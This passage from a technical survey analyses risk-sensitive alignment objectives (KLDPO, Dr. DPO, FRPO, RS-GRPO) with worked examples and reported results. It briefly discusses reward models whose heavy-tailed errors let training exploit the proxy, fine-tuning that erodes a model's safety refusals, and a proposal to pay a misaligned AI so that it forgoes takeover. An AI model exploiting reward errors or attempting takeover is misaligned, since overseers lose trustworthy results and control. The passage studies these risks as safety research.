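(1 − ε) · E[σ(m)] + ε · E[1 − σ(m)] = ε + (1 − 2ε) · E[σ(m)]

For any ε below one half, the model that maximises this also maximises the clean objective. But the flips weaken the signal. At ε = 0.4, raising the clean average from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the noisy one by only 0.02, so a finite dataset may still lead to a worse model. The identity holds only if β′ is exactly 1, because otherwise the contributions of a label and its opposite don't add up to a constant. It also requires the flips to be equally likely everywhere. If annotators err more often on harmful prompts, as Ghafouri and colleagues' findings suggest, those prompts lose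 more influence than others, and where most labels are wrong the model learns the wrong preference.

Real disagreement is a harder problem. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the rest prefer B, and the model can set its margin for this pair freely. DPO's loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%, which matches the annotators. KLDPO's loss at τ = 1 is lowest at 55%, because it gives extra weight to the minority. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 has no finite optimum, so the probability keeps moving towards 100% as training continues. That would be the right answer if everyone preferred A and a random process had flipped 40% of the labels, but the dataset would look the same as one with real disagreement.

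### How KLDPO weights a batch

Xu and colleagues define KLDPO as a worst case over a ball of radius ρ, but their practical algorithm has no ρ in it. The developer chooses a temperature, and each update has three steps:

1. Compute the DPO loss of every pair in the batch.
2. Subtract the batch mean from each loss, divide by τ and exponentiate to get the weights.
3. Add up the weighted losses and take a gradient step.

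Each pair's weight is therefore relative to the other pairs in its batch, not to the whole dataset. Batches had 64 pairs in Xu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments and 128 in their Llama experiments. Large training runs split each batch among several processors, and the few pairs on each processor give a noisy estimate of the mean loss, so Xu and colleagues' code collects the losses from every processor before computing the mean.

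Subtracting the mean loss would make no difference if the weights were then rescaled to sum to one, because adding a constant to every loss leaves the rescaled weights unchanged. It matters only if the mean replaces the exact normalising constant, which is the entropic risk. Xu and colleagues prove that the exact constant is at least as large as the mean. Without rescaling, using the mean therefore makes the weights too large, and more so at low temperatures.

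The algorithm's listing also doesn't specify whether the gradient treats the weights as constants. If the weights are held constant, the update is the gradient of entropic risk. If the gradient also passes through rescaled weights, each pair's weight is multiplied by 1 + (L − L̄)/τ, where L̄ is the weighted mean loss. This factor is negative for any pair whose loss is more than τ below L̄. In the earlier dataset of nine pairs with a loss of 0.2 and one with a loss of 2.0, the tenth pair's share at τ = 0.5 would rise from 0.80 to 1.37. The other nine would have a combined share of −0.37, so training would increase their loss even though the model had ranked them correctly.

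Dr. DPO doesn't have this ambiguity. Wu and colleagues' published code computes the loss as minus β′ times the logarithm of the batch average of exp(−L/β′), and ordinary automatic differentiation then gives the right weights. The loss still depends on the batch, because with a single pair the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving the plain DPO loss. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* identifies this as a general weakness of tilting when data arrive one example at a time. It could also affect language model training that computes the loss separately on very small parts of a batch.

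### How sharp the temperatures are

Xu and colleagues' experiments use temperatures from 1 to 0.005. Training at the lowest temperatures is close to training only on the pair with the highest loss in each batch.

| Temperature τ | Model trained at this temperature | Multiplier on the pair's weight | Pair's share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Llama-3.2-1B | 1.6 | 1.3% |
| 0.05 | Llama-3.2-1B | 2.7 | 2.1% |
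| 0.01 | Llama-3.1-8B | 148 | 54% |
| 0.005 | Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B | 22,000 | 99.4% |

Ordinary DPO would give the pair 0.8% of the weight. A gap of 0.05 is not unusual. The Llama runs used β = 0.01, so a shift of 10 in the log-probability of the preferred response, relative to the rejected one, changes a pair's margin by only 0.1. Near a margin of zero, that changes the loss by about 0.05. Responses in these experiments could be up to 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and a shift of 10 spread over a few hundred tokens is small for each token. All the losses and weights are equal at the start of training, but the weight can become concentrated soon after the model starts to change.

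Xu and colleagues also prove how fast the estimated parameters approach the ones that would be best with unlimited data. With n preference pairs, the error shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/4) for KLDPO, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO, so halving the error bound takes sixteen times as many pairs instead of four. The slower rate may be a limit of the proof more than of the method, since Xu and colleagues leave open whether a faster rate is possible. The KLDPO result also measures distance to the minimiser of the worst-case loss, which can differ from the true parameters used in the DPO result.

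The constant in front of the rate is a more serious limitation. The bound on the squared error contains the square root of exp(L_max/τ_min)/n, where L_max is the largest possible loss, τ_min is the lowest temperature that the ball can require, and n is the number of pairs. The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to exp(L_max/τ_min). Every DPO loss starts at log 2, so L_max is at least 0.69. With τ_min = 0.005, the exponential is more than 10^60, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for training at the lowest temperatures in the experiments. The theorem also assumes a simplified model whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters up to normalisation, and data that cover the relevant differences between responses under every distribution in the ball. It applies to the exact minimiser for a fixed radius, which the fixed-temperature algorithm does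 not compute.

### KLDPO under shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues tested KLDPO in three settings. In the GPT-2 experiment with fear and anger, KLDPO with τ at 0.5, 0.75 or 1 had a fairly stable score across the whole range of test preferences, and it scored higher than DPO once the preferences had shifted.

For the second setting they used ArmoRM, a reward model that gives separate scores for qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on preferences that weighted two of these scores equally, then evaluated it on five measures, three of which were not used in training. KLDPO beat DPO on all five measures for each of three training combinations.

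The third setting used larger models. For each prompt, Xu and colleagues generated ten responses, scored them with ArmoRM, and made a preference pair from the best and worst. They evaluated the trained models on a public set of benchmarks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as fractions of the maximum score.

| Benchmark | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
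| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| MMLU (knowledge across subjects) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The gains on IFEval and MATH are large, and so is the loss on MUSR. At τ = 0.01, most of the MUSR decline came from two types of question. The score fell from 0.40 to 0.26 on questions about where characters would look for objects, and from 0.35 to 0.28 on questions about assigning people to tasks. On murder mysteries it fell only from 0.56 to 0.54.

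It's unclear how much of this comes from robustness to shifted preferences, because the benchmarks measure abilities rather than agreement with a different group of people. The comparison also leaves out the model's scores before preference training, so it can't show whether KLDPO taught the model more than DPO did or damaged it less. There is some evidence of damage. DPO's score on IFEval fell from 0.62 after two epochs (passes through the data) to 0.53 after four, and a score of 0.03 on MATH is low for a model of this kind. The emotion and ArmoRM experiments test robustness to shifted preferences more directly, but they use small models and preferences from reward models instead of people.

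### Wasserstein DPO and unseen pairs

KLDPO can only reweight pairs that are already in the dataset. Xu and colleagues' other method, Wasserstein DPO, measures the difference between two distributions by how far probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Its ball therefore includes distributions with pairs that are not in the dataset but are close to pairs that are.

The practical version adds a penalty to the DPO loss based on how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly. Text has no slight changes in this sense, so the algorithm measures the change with respect to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Most points between two embeddings correspond to no actual token, and it isn't clear that a small step in this space resembles a realistic change in what users ask or prefer. The penalty also takes a second gradient computation,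 and Xu and colleagues did not have the resources to run it on the 8B model. On Llama-3.2-3B, it raised IFEval from 0.55 to 0.62, while KLDPO at τ = 0.005 raised it to 0.74. (Another robust version of DPO uses total variation as its distance, which leads to objectives closer to CVaR.)

### Dr. DPO with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues' main experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and the roughly 170,000 dialogues in HH-RLHF. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 40% of the training pairs and trained with β = 0.1 and β′ = 1. Preference accuracy is the percentage of test pairs on which the model's margin has the same sign as the label. The table includes rDPO, the loss from *Provably Robust DPO* that requires an assumed error rate.

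| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63 | 64.37 | 66.22 |
| 10% | 62.27 | 62.72 | 65.38 |
| 20% | 61.28 | 62.53 | 64.19 |
| 30% | 58.54 | 60.56 | 62.65 |
| 40% | 55.23 | 57.11 | 58.83 |

Dr. DPO is ahead at every level of noise, including zero. Wu and colleagues interpret its lead at zero noise as a sign that the original dataset already contains wrong labels, which fits the 39% of HH-RLHF labels that Pan and colleagues' program flagged. Dr. DPO may also lead for the simpler reason that it trains on something close to the score that the table reports. At β′ = 1, it maximises the average of σ(m), which is a smoothed version of preference accuracy.

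Wu and colleagues also measured win rate, the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the one that annotators had chosen. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO's win rate was 61.65% and DPO's was 49.00%. Dr. DPO also stayed closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 7.96 compared with 8.32 for DPO, so greater drift does not explain its higher win rate. With no labels flipped, however, Dr. DPO's win rate was only 56.67%, so label noise apparently improved its responses. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, its win rate also rose with noise, from 53.62% to 56.71%. The theory does not predict this improvement, and preference accuracy fell over the same range. The win rates support the ranking of the two methods, but they are less reliable evidence of the size of the gap.

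Dr. DPO also beat DPO on Llama 2 13B, with a win rate of 63.67% against 59.05%, and by a larger margin on a dataset of Reddit summaries. Wu and colleagues found that the best β′ fell as they flipped more labels, so the best loss was more risk-seeking when the data was noisier. Random flips cannot move the optimum at β′ = 1, and the experiments confirm that Dr. DPO handles them well in practice. The experiments provide less evidence about annotators who make the same mistake repeatedly, because a model can learn a consistent mistake, and Dr. DPO would then give the mistaken labels more weight than the correct ones.

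### Why the loss cannot separate a minority from a mistake

KLDPO and Dr. DPO each do well on the problem they were designed for. Xu and colleagues tested KLDPO on shifts in preference, and Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on wrong labels, but neither group reports the other's test for its own method. At the temperatures where KLDPO did well on the benchmarks, a single wrong label could dominate a batch.

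Tuning the temperature does not resolve the conflict, because both methods compute a pair's weight from the losses alone. If pairs from a neglected group and pairs with wrong labels have the same losses, as in the earlier medical example, both methods give them the same weight.

Some methods add an assumption to make up for this. DORO, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2021 for machine learning in general, assumes that a certain share of the data consists of outliers. It discards that share of examples, starting with the highest losses, and applies a worst-case objective to the rest. For example, eight of ten pairs might have a loss of 0.2, one pair from a minority group a loss of 1.0, and one mislabeled pair a loss of 2.0. Exponential tilting at τ = 0.5 gives the mislabeled pair 74% of the weight and the minority pair 10%. If the developer first discards the pair with the highest loss,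 the minority pair gets 38%. But if the minority and mislabeled pairs' losses were swapped, the same procedure would discard the minority pair and give the mislabeled pair 38%. The approach works only when mislabeled pairs have higher losses than pairs reflecting neglected preferences.

Group labels are a more reliable source of information. Li, Beirami and colleagues extend tilting to two levels, so that a developer can use a negative tilt within each group and a positive tilt across groups. In an invented dataset of 100 pairs, 90 come from a majority and 10 from a minority. A tenth of the labels in each group are wrong, and these pairs have a loss of 3.0. The correctly labelled pairs have a loss of 0.2 in the majority and 1.2 in the minority. With a temperature of 0.5 at both levels, the minority's share of the weight rises from 10% to 45%, while the share of the wrong labels falls from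 10% to about 0.2%. Tilting can raise the minority's weight and suppress wrong labels together here because most labels within each group are right and the group labels identify which high losses belong together. However, many preference datasets do not record who the annotators were or which users they represent.

A third approach is based on how much evidence there is for each response. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) guards against errors in the estimated rewards instead of in the weighting of the data. It subtracts a margin of uncertainty from each response's estimated reward, and this margin is larger if annotators have rarely compared the response with others. The trained model then avoids poorly tested responses whatever their loss. In a small simulated world with safe and risky actions, this raised the average return from 0.570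 to 0.609 and cut violations of the safety constraint by 73%. For a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, the paper tested a simpler reweighting based on margins, and preference accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed at 58%.

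## Risk in the rewards of a model's own responses

KLDPO and Dr. DPO reweight the pairs in a fixed dataset. In RLHF, the model writes its own responses and a reward model scores them, so the objective can also take an exponential average over responses. Giving extra weight to large values is risk-seeking when the values are rewards, whereas it was risk-averse for losses.

### What RLHF's best value measures

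For a single prompt, RLHF maximises E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). This is the penalised problem behind entropic risk, with rewards in place of losses, the reference model in place of the dataset and β in place of τ. The best model is again an exponential tilt, proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and the maximum is

best value = β · log E_ref[exp(r/β)]

In an invented example, the reference model gives one of four equally likely responses to a prompt, and β is 0.2.

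| Response | Reward | Reference model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Good | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Fair | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Harmful | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The reference model's mean reward is 0.60 and the trained model's is 0.90. After the penalty, the best value is 0.79. If all four responses had a reward of 0.60, the reference model's mean would be the same, but the best value would be only 0.60. The formula is therefore risk-seeking in the reference model's rewards. Spread raises the best value because training can move probability towards the upper tail.

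The RLHF objective depends on the trained model's own rewards only through their mean. If two trained models have the same mean reward and the same divergence from the reference model, the objective scores them equally, even if one earns steady rewards and the other alternates between excellent and harmful responses. RLHF is thus risk-seeking about the rewards available from the reference model and risk-neutral about the rewards of the model it produces.

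### A maximum over models is a best case

Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO is already robust to one kind of noise, poor text in the reference model's training data. They maximise expected reward over all models within a distance η of the reference model, and describe this as optimising reward under the worst-case noise distribution. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the solution, which recovers DPO's expression for the reward with a constant equal to minus the best value above.

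The expression is correct, but the solution is the most favourable distribution in the ball, as with Dr. DPO. In the example, it puts 73% of the probability on the excellent response, whereas a worst-case distribution would favour the harmful one.

The experiments in the same paper can be explained without an adversary. Wu and colleagues degraded the reference model by mixing poor responses into its supervised fine-tuning data, and left the preference data unchanged. On film reviews, when all the fine-tuning data was low-quality, a β of 0.01 worked better than 0.1. On HH-RLHF, the best β fell as the share of poor data rose. A low β lets the model move further from a bad starting point, which is a good reason to lower it, but the developer is hoping that the responses further away are better.

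They also give the formula β = √(Var/2η) for the β that matches a radius η, where Var is the variance of the reward under the reference model. The formula again relies on the small-ball approximation. In the example, where the trained model's divergence is 0.59, it gives a β of 0.30 instead of the true 0.20.

### The same penalty as protection against a wrong reward

The KL penalty does guard against one kind of worst case, in which the reward function varies. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version of this for concave objectives in reinforcement learning. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which changes of reward the KL penalty protects against.

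Imagine an adversary who subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response, where a negative Δ is an increase. The adversary has to satisfy

E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1

The bound behind entropic risk says that E_π[Δ] is at most β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) plus β times the logarithm of that average. The logarithm is zero or less, so

E_π[r − Δ] ≥ E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The two sides are equal when Δ = β log(π/π_ref), which is the adversary's best choice. For any fixed model, the RLHF objective therefore equals the model's mean reward under the worst allowed change. (Brekelmans and colleagues write β for the inverse of RLHF's β.) The margin in DPO is the difference between the values of this worst change for the preferred and rejected responses.

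In the example, the adversary lowers the reward of the excellent response by 0.21 and raises those of the other three by 0.09, 0.19 and 0.69. Every response then has a reward of 0.79. Brekelmans and colleagues call this an indifference condition, since shifting probability between responses can no longer raise the model's mean reward. Husain and colleagues emphasise that the regularised model is optimal for the worst-case reward, but for a single prompt with a KL penalty, every model is optimal for that reward because all responses tie. The lower bound is more informative, because it guarantees the trained model a mean reward of at least 0.79 under every change the constraint allows.

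Both readings are true of the same number, because RLHF finds the model with the highest value under the worst-case change to the reward. The best value of 0.79 is above the reference model's mean of 0.60 because the developer can choose among responses, and below the trained model's nominal mean of 0.90 because the reward may be wrong. Bhole and colleagues similarly combine two attitudes in control problems, with one KL weight on the controller's actions and another on how the world responds. The sign of the second weight makes the controller optimistic or pessimistic about the world, and in both cases the controller picks its actions favourably.

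The constraint caps the reduction for a response with reference probability p at β · log(1/p). The cap is 0.28 for each response in the example and 2.8 for a response with a probability of one in a million. It depends on how often the reference model gives a response, not on how many human comparisons support the reward.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, constructed a case where this matters. There are three possible responses, with true rewards between 0 and 1. The dataset covers the best one well but contains only one comparison involving a bad one, and an annotator may prefer the bad response in that comparison by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO and several related methods then learn a model whose mean reward is more than 0.15 below the best achievable. This happens with a probability of at least about 10%, regardless of the dataset's size or the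 value of β in DPO. Their method, POWER-DL, uses a robust reward objective and also adjusts labels that the data support poorly. It beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to general instructions.

Another option is to make the reward model itself pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), models trained on an ordinary reward did much better with the KL penalty than without it. With a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic, they did better without the penalty, which ruled out good models. This is consistent with viewing the KL penalty as a rough substitute for knowing where the reward is unreliable.

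### Reward errors with heavy tails

Suppose the reward used in training, U, is the true value V plus an error X. The same bound gives

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β · log E_ref[exp(X/β)]

The last term is the entropic risk of the error under the reference model. If it is small, a high value of the RLHF objective guarantees a high true value. If X has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential, the term is infinite at every β, so a high value of the objective no longer guarantees a high true value.

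Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this is more than a gap in the proof. When the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a model can have an arbitrarily high mean reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a model almost always behaves like the reference model, but very occasionally gives a response with an enormous reward. Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x². Rewards above 1,000 then average 2,000, so raising their probability to 0.5% adds about 10 to the mean, with a divergence of about 0.04. Rewards above a million average two million, so raising their probability to 0.0005% also adds about 10, with a divergence of about 0.00007. If the enormous rewards are errors, the model is no more useful than the reference model. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure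 once it becomes a target.

In a positive counterpart to this result, lowering β raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes related results that depend mainly on which of the two has the heavier tail. Optimising the proxy keeps helping when the true value does, and can become harmful when the error does.

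To test whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with one of them, Starling 7B. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though the one for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for adversarial inputs. A model that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in mean reward, at a divergence of about 13. These are small models from 2023, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. A bounded reward rules out the problem in its strict form, and even with an unbounded one, the model may never produce the extreme responses during training. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error and true value are independent in practice, which weakens the positive result.

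In the main follow-up, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence of an order α above 1, which penalizes a model more for making a rare response much more common. The best model then weights each response by a power of the amount by which its reward exceeds a threshold, and drops responses below the threshold. With α = 2 the weight grows only linearly with the reward, whereas in the KL solution it grows exponentially. The authors prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in mean reward when the reward's tail falls like exp(−x^θ), for any positive θ. This covers some heavy tails, those with θ below 1, but not power laws such as the 1/x² example. They also prove a similar limit for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest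 reward.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using a small reward model and scored its responses with a stronger one. They had to create heavy tails by raising rewards to powers of up to 10, because common open reward models still look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Under KL regularisation, a higher training reward then no longer reliably meant a higher score from the stronger model. Higher-order Rényi penalties made the relation steadier and also helped against deliberate attacks on the reward model. Since the heavy tails were artificial, there is little evidence so far that this failure occurs with ordinary reward models.

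### FRPO and the worst later fine-tuning

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply a worst case to the trained model's own responses. Their concern is what happens after training. A developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, someone else fine-tunes it on school mathematics, and the refusals weaken. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), looks for a model π that keeps a high reward under any later version Q within a KL ball around it:

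maximise over π: min over Q of E_Q[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(Q ‖ π) averages at most ρ over prompts

The ball is centred on the trained model, and the minimum is over distributions of responses. Charging a price λ for the divergence of Q gives, for each prompt,

min over Q of E_Q[r] + λ · KL(Q ‖ π) = −λ · log E_π[exp(−r/λ)]

The worst Q is proportional to π · exp(−r/λ), so it gives more weight than π does to responses with low rewards. Averaging over prompts, subtracting λρ and maximizing over λ gives the exact worst case. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead choose λ by hand, so λρ is a constant and they can drop it. The remaining objective is a risk-averse valuation of the rewards of the model's own responses, minus the usual penalty.

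Before training, the model in the example gives each response with probability 0.25. With λ = 0.2, the worst Q gives the harmful response a probability of 0.87 and the excellent one 0.01. Under this Q, the mean reward is 0.17 and the divergence is 0.90, which gives an FRPO value of 0.35. For the same four rewards, the risk-seeking formula gives 0.79, the average is 0.60, and the risk-averse formula gives 0.35.

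Q can change the responses to a prompt but not how often users send it, so the logarithm is inside the average over prompts. FRPO is therefore risk-averse about the responses to each prompt and risk-neutral across prompts. If every response to a prompt is equally bad, that prompt gets no extra weight.

The small-ball approximation also applies here. The worst case is roughly the mean reward minus √(2ρ · Var), and the temperature is roughly √(Var/(2ρ)). In the example, these formulas give 0.17 and 0.24, close to the exact values of 0.17 and 0.20.

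#### The algorithm

FRPO modifies GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. One FRPO update works as follows:

1. Sample a group of responses to each prompt (eight in the experiments), score them and subtract the group's mean reward from each.
2. Average exp(−A/λ) over the group, where A is the centred reward, weighting each term by how much more likely the current model is to write the response than the model that sampled it. An upper cap on this ratio keeps very bad responses from destabilising training. There is no lower cap, so training can push their probability towards zero.
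3. Take −λ times the logarithm, correct it for the small group size, add a baseline term, subtract the KL penalty and take a gradient step.

The baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, but without it training would push down the probability of every response in the group, and in a test without it the model collapsed into gibberish. The logarithm of a sample average is biased, so the correction for group size uses the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each response left out in turn. This cuts the bias from order 1/G to order 1/G² for a group of G responses. Training curves looked the same without the correction, but the models lost more of their safety in later fine-tuning.

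#### Safety after later fine-tuning

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-v0.1-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either FRPO or GRPO, using the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts for both methods. They included the harmless prompts to discourage needless refusals. They then fine-tuned the FRPO and GRPO models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

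With λ = 0.2, the FRPO models kept more of their refusals than the GRPO models on both datasets. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, they had the highest refusal rates on the HarmBench benchmark of all the models compared, including several built to resist fine-tuning. After GSM8K, one of those resistant models, Llama-3-RR, did better than FRPO. The FRPO models still learned the new task. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Mistral scored 56.2% on it with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO. Across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and other settings, FRPO again preserved more of the safety reward than GRPO.

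The clearest numbers come from an experiment on forgetting mathematics. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained first on mathematics and then on code.

| First-stage training | MATH500 before code | MATH500 after code | MBPP+ (coding) after code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
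| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

The gain of 22 points is large compared with the spread of about 2 points between runs, and coding performance barely dropped. More risk aversion is not always better, though. The best λ was ten times higher than for safety, which Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute to the standard deviation of the rewards also being about ten times higher.

The paper also uses the small-radius formula to predict the temperature λ. For safety, a standard deviation of 0.07 and divergences of 0.02 to 0.3 give temperatures between 0.09 and 0.35, a range that includes 0.2. But those divergences are per token, while ρ in the derivation applies to whole responses. For a response of 100 tokens, 0.3 per token is about 30 in total, and the formula would give a temperature of 0.009. The prediction is better treated as a rule of thumb that worked in two settings.

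It's also unclear why FRPO works. The approximation suggests it should reduce the spread of rewards, yet the standard deviation at the end of safety training was about the same for GRPO and for FRPO at every λ. The difference may lie in the lowest rewards, which a standard deviation describes poorly, or in how the model arrived at its responses.

The protection also has limits in practice. Most of the tested fine-tuning runs stayed below 0.3 per token, and above that both the models' helpfulness and their safety collapsed. The later datasets were ordinary, so these results apply more to accidental damage than to deliberate attempts to remove safeguards. When the later stage was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, smaller values of λ preserved more safety but made the models slightly less helpful.

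### Seeking risk to widen exploration

For reasoning tasks, some researchers want the opposite attitude. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often makes a model more reliable on its first attempt while narrowing the range of solutions it tries. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, respond by maximising

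τ · log E_π[exp(r/τ)]

In the paper, β stands for 1/τ. The objective resembles the best value of RLHF, but it averages over the trained model's own responses, so the attitude to risk changes which model training prefers. The paper's method, RS-GRPO, changes only how GRPO turns rewards into pushes on the probability of each response. At a temperature of 0.2, the pushes for the four responses in the example are as follows.

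| Response | Reward | GRPO | FRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | +0.40 | +0.19 | +0.38 |
| Good | 0.7 | +0.10 | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Fair | 0.6 | 0.00 | +0.14 | −0.12 |
| Harmful | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.19 |

FRPO strongly discourages the harmful response and treats the other three almost alike. RS-GRPO reinforces only the excellent response, and discourages the good one even though its reward is above average. In a toy problem with 100 actions, Jiang and colleagues started the model near an action with a reward of 0.6, while the best action had a reward of 1.0. With ordinary training, the reward stayed at 0.6. Risk-seeking training found the best action when 1/τ was 4 or higher, although very high values slowed training.

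When the reward is 0 or 1, the objective's risk sensitivity also determines how much weight each problem gets. Ordinary training gives an extra percentage point of success the same weight on every problem. RS-GRPO at τ = 0.5 gives it 3.2 times as much weight as ordinary training does on a problem the model never solves, and 0.43 times as much on one it always solves. For FRPO at λ = 2, the corresponding figures are 0.79 and 1.30, so it puts more weight on problems the model already mostly solves.

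Other methods directly optimise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. That objective favours hard problems even more strongly. For k = 32, once the model solves a problem at least half the time, raising its success rate further adds almost nothing to the objective, which can hold back its accuracy on a single attempt. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with two pass@k methods from 2025 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

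| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.9 | 28.7 |
| GRPO | 26.6 | 45.3 |
| RS-GRPO | 28.6 | 48.3 |
| Pass@k method of Chen and colleagues | 26.3 | 49.8 |
| Pass@k method of Mahdavi and colleagues | 26.2 | 51.0 |

RS-GRPO improved on GRPO at both one and 32 attempts, while the pass@k methods gained more at 32 but did slightly worse at one. Optimizing for the upper tail is less dangerous here than with a learned reward, because an answer checker gives bounded scores and a correct answer really is better. However, RS-GRPO made models less reliable on some easy problems. Compared with GRPO, accuracy fell from perfect to between 60% and 100% on 3% of problems, and moved the other way on only 1%. The RS-GRPO versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also still did worse than their base models when all were given hundreds of attempts.

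## What attitude to risk the exponential average expresses

KLDPO, FRPO and RS-GRPO all replace a mean with an exponential average. In the economic theory of choice under risk, the same formula describes a decision-maker whose dislike of a gamble depends on its size but not on how much they already have.

### Exponential utility and the certainty equivalent

In expected utility theory, a decision-maker has a utility function u and picks the option with the highest average utility. Exponential utility is u(x) = −exp(−x/τ), where x is an amount of money or reward. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is the sure amount c that is exactly as good as the gamble. Setting u(c) equal to E[u(X)] and solving gives

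c = −τ · log E[exp(−X/τ)]

The certainty equivalent is the value that FRPO assigns to a model's rewards. For a loss L = −X, the certainty equivalent of X is minus the entropic risk of L, so minimising the entropic risk maximises the certainty equivalent.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a coin toss between $100 and nothing. With τ = $100, the toss has a certainty equivalent of about $38, so the agent prefers the toss to a sure $37 but not to a sure $39.

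Economists measure risk aversion at x by −u″(x)/u′(x), the Arrow-Pratt coefficient. For exponential utility the coefficient is 1/τ at every x, so they call this attitude constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). The only other utility functions with a constant coefficient are linear, and these are risk-neutral. The following gambles, each with two equally likely results, illustrate this at τ = $100.

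| Gamble | Mean | Certainty equivalent | Discount for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 or $0 | $50 | $38.0 | $12.0 |
| $1,100 or $1,000 | $1,050 | $1,038.0 | $12.0 |
| $200 or $0 | $100 | $56.6 | $43.4 |

Adding $1,000 to both results leaves the discount at $12, but doubling both results more than triples it. The agent prefers the first gamble to a sure $35 but prefers a sure $70 to the third gamble, even though every amount has doubled. This happens because the third gamble's certainty equivalent, $56.6, is twice the first gamble's certainty equivalent at τ = $50, which is $28.3. Doubling the rewards therefore changes choices in the same way as doubling the coefficient of risk aversion.

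Exponential utility is bounded above but not below. Thornley and MacAskill (2026) use the upper bound in *Risk-Averse AIs*, which proposes making AI systems risk-averse about money and computing power, so that a misaligned system would accept a modest payment instead of attempting a takeover. At τ = $100, an agent prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of any larger sum. At τ = $1 million, the $394 must rise to about $3.94 million for the same preference to hold, and the agent values a coin toss between $2,001 and nothing at about $1,000, almost its mean. How cautious an agent is at a given temperature therefore depends on the spread of the outcomes.

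### How the scale of the reward sets the attitude

The Bradley-Terry model determines rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. In an exponential average over the responses to one prompt, this constant doesn't change the responses' relative weights. But if the average covers several prompts, adding a positive constant to every reward for one prompt lowers that prompt's weight.

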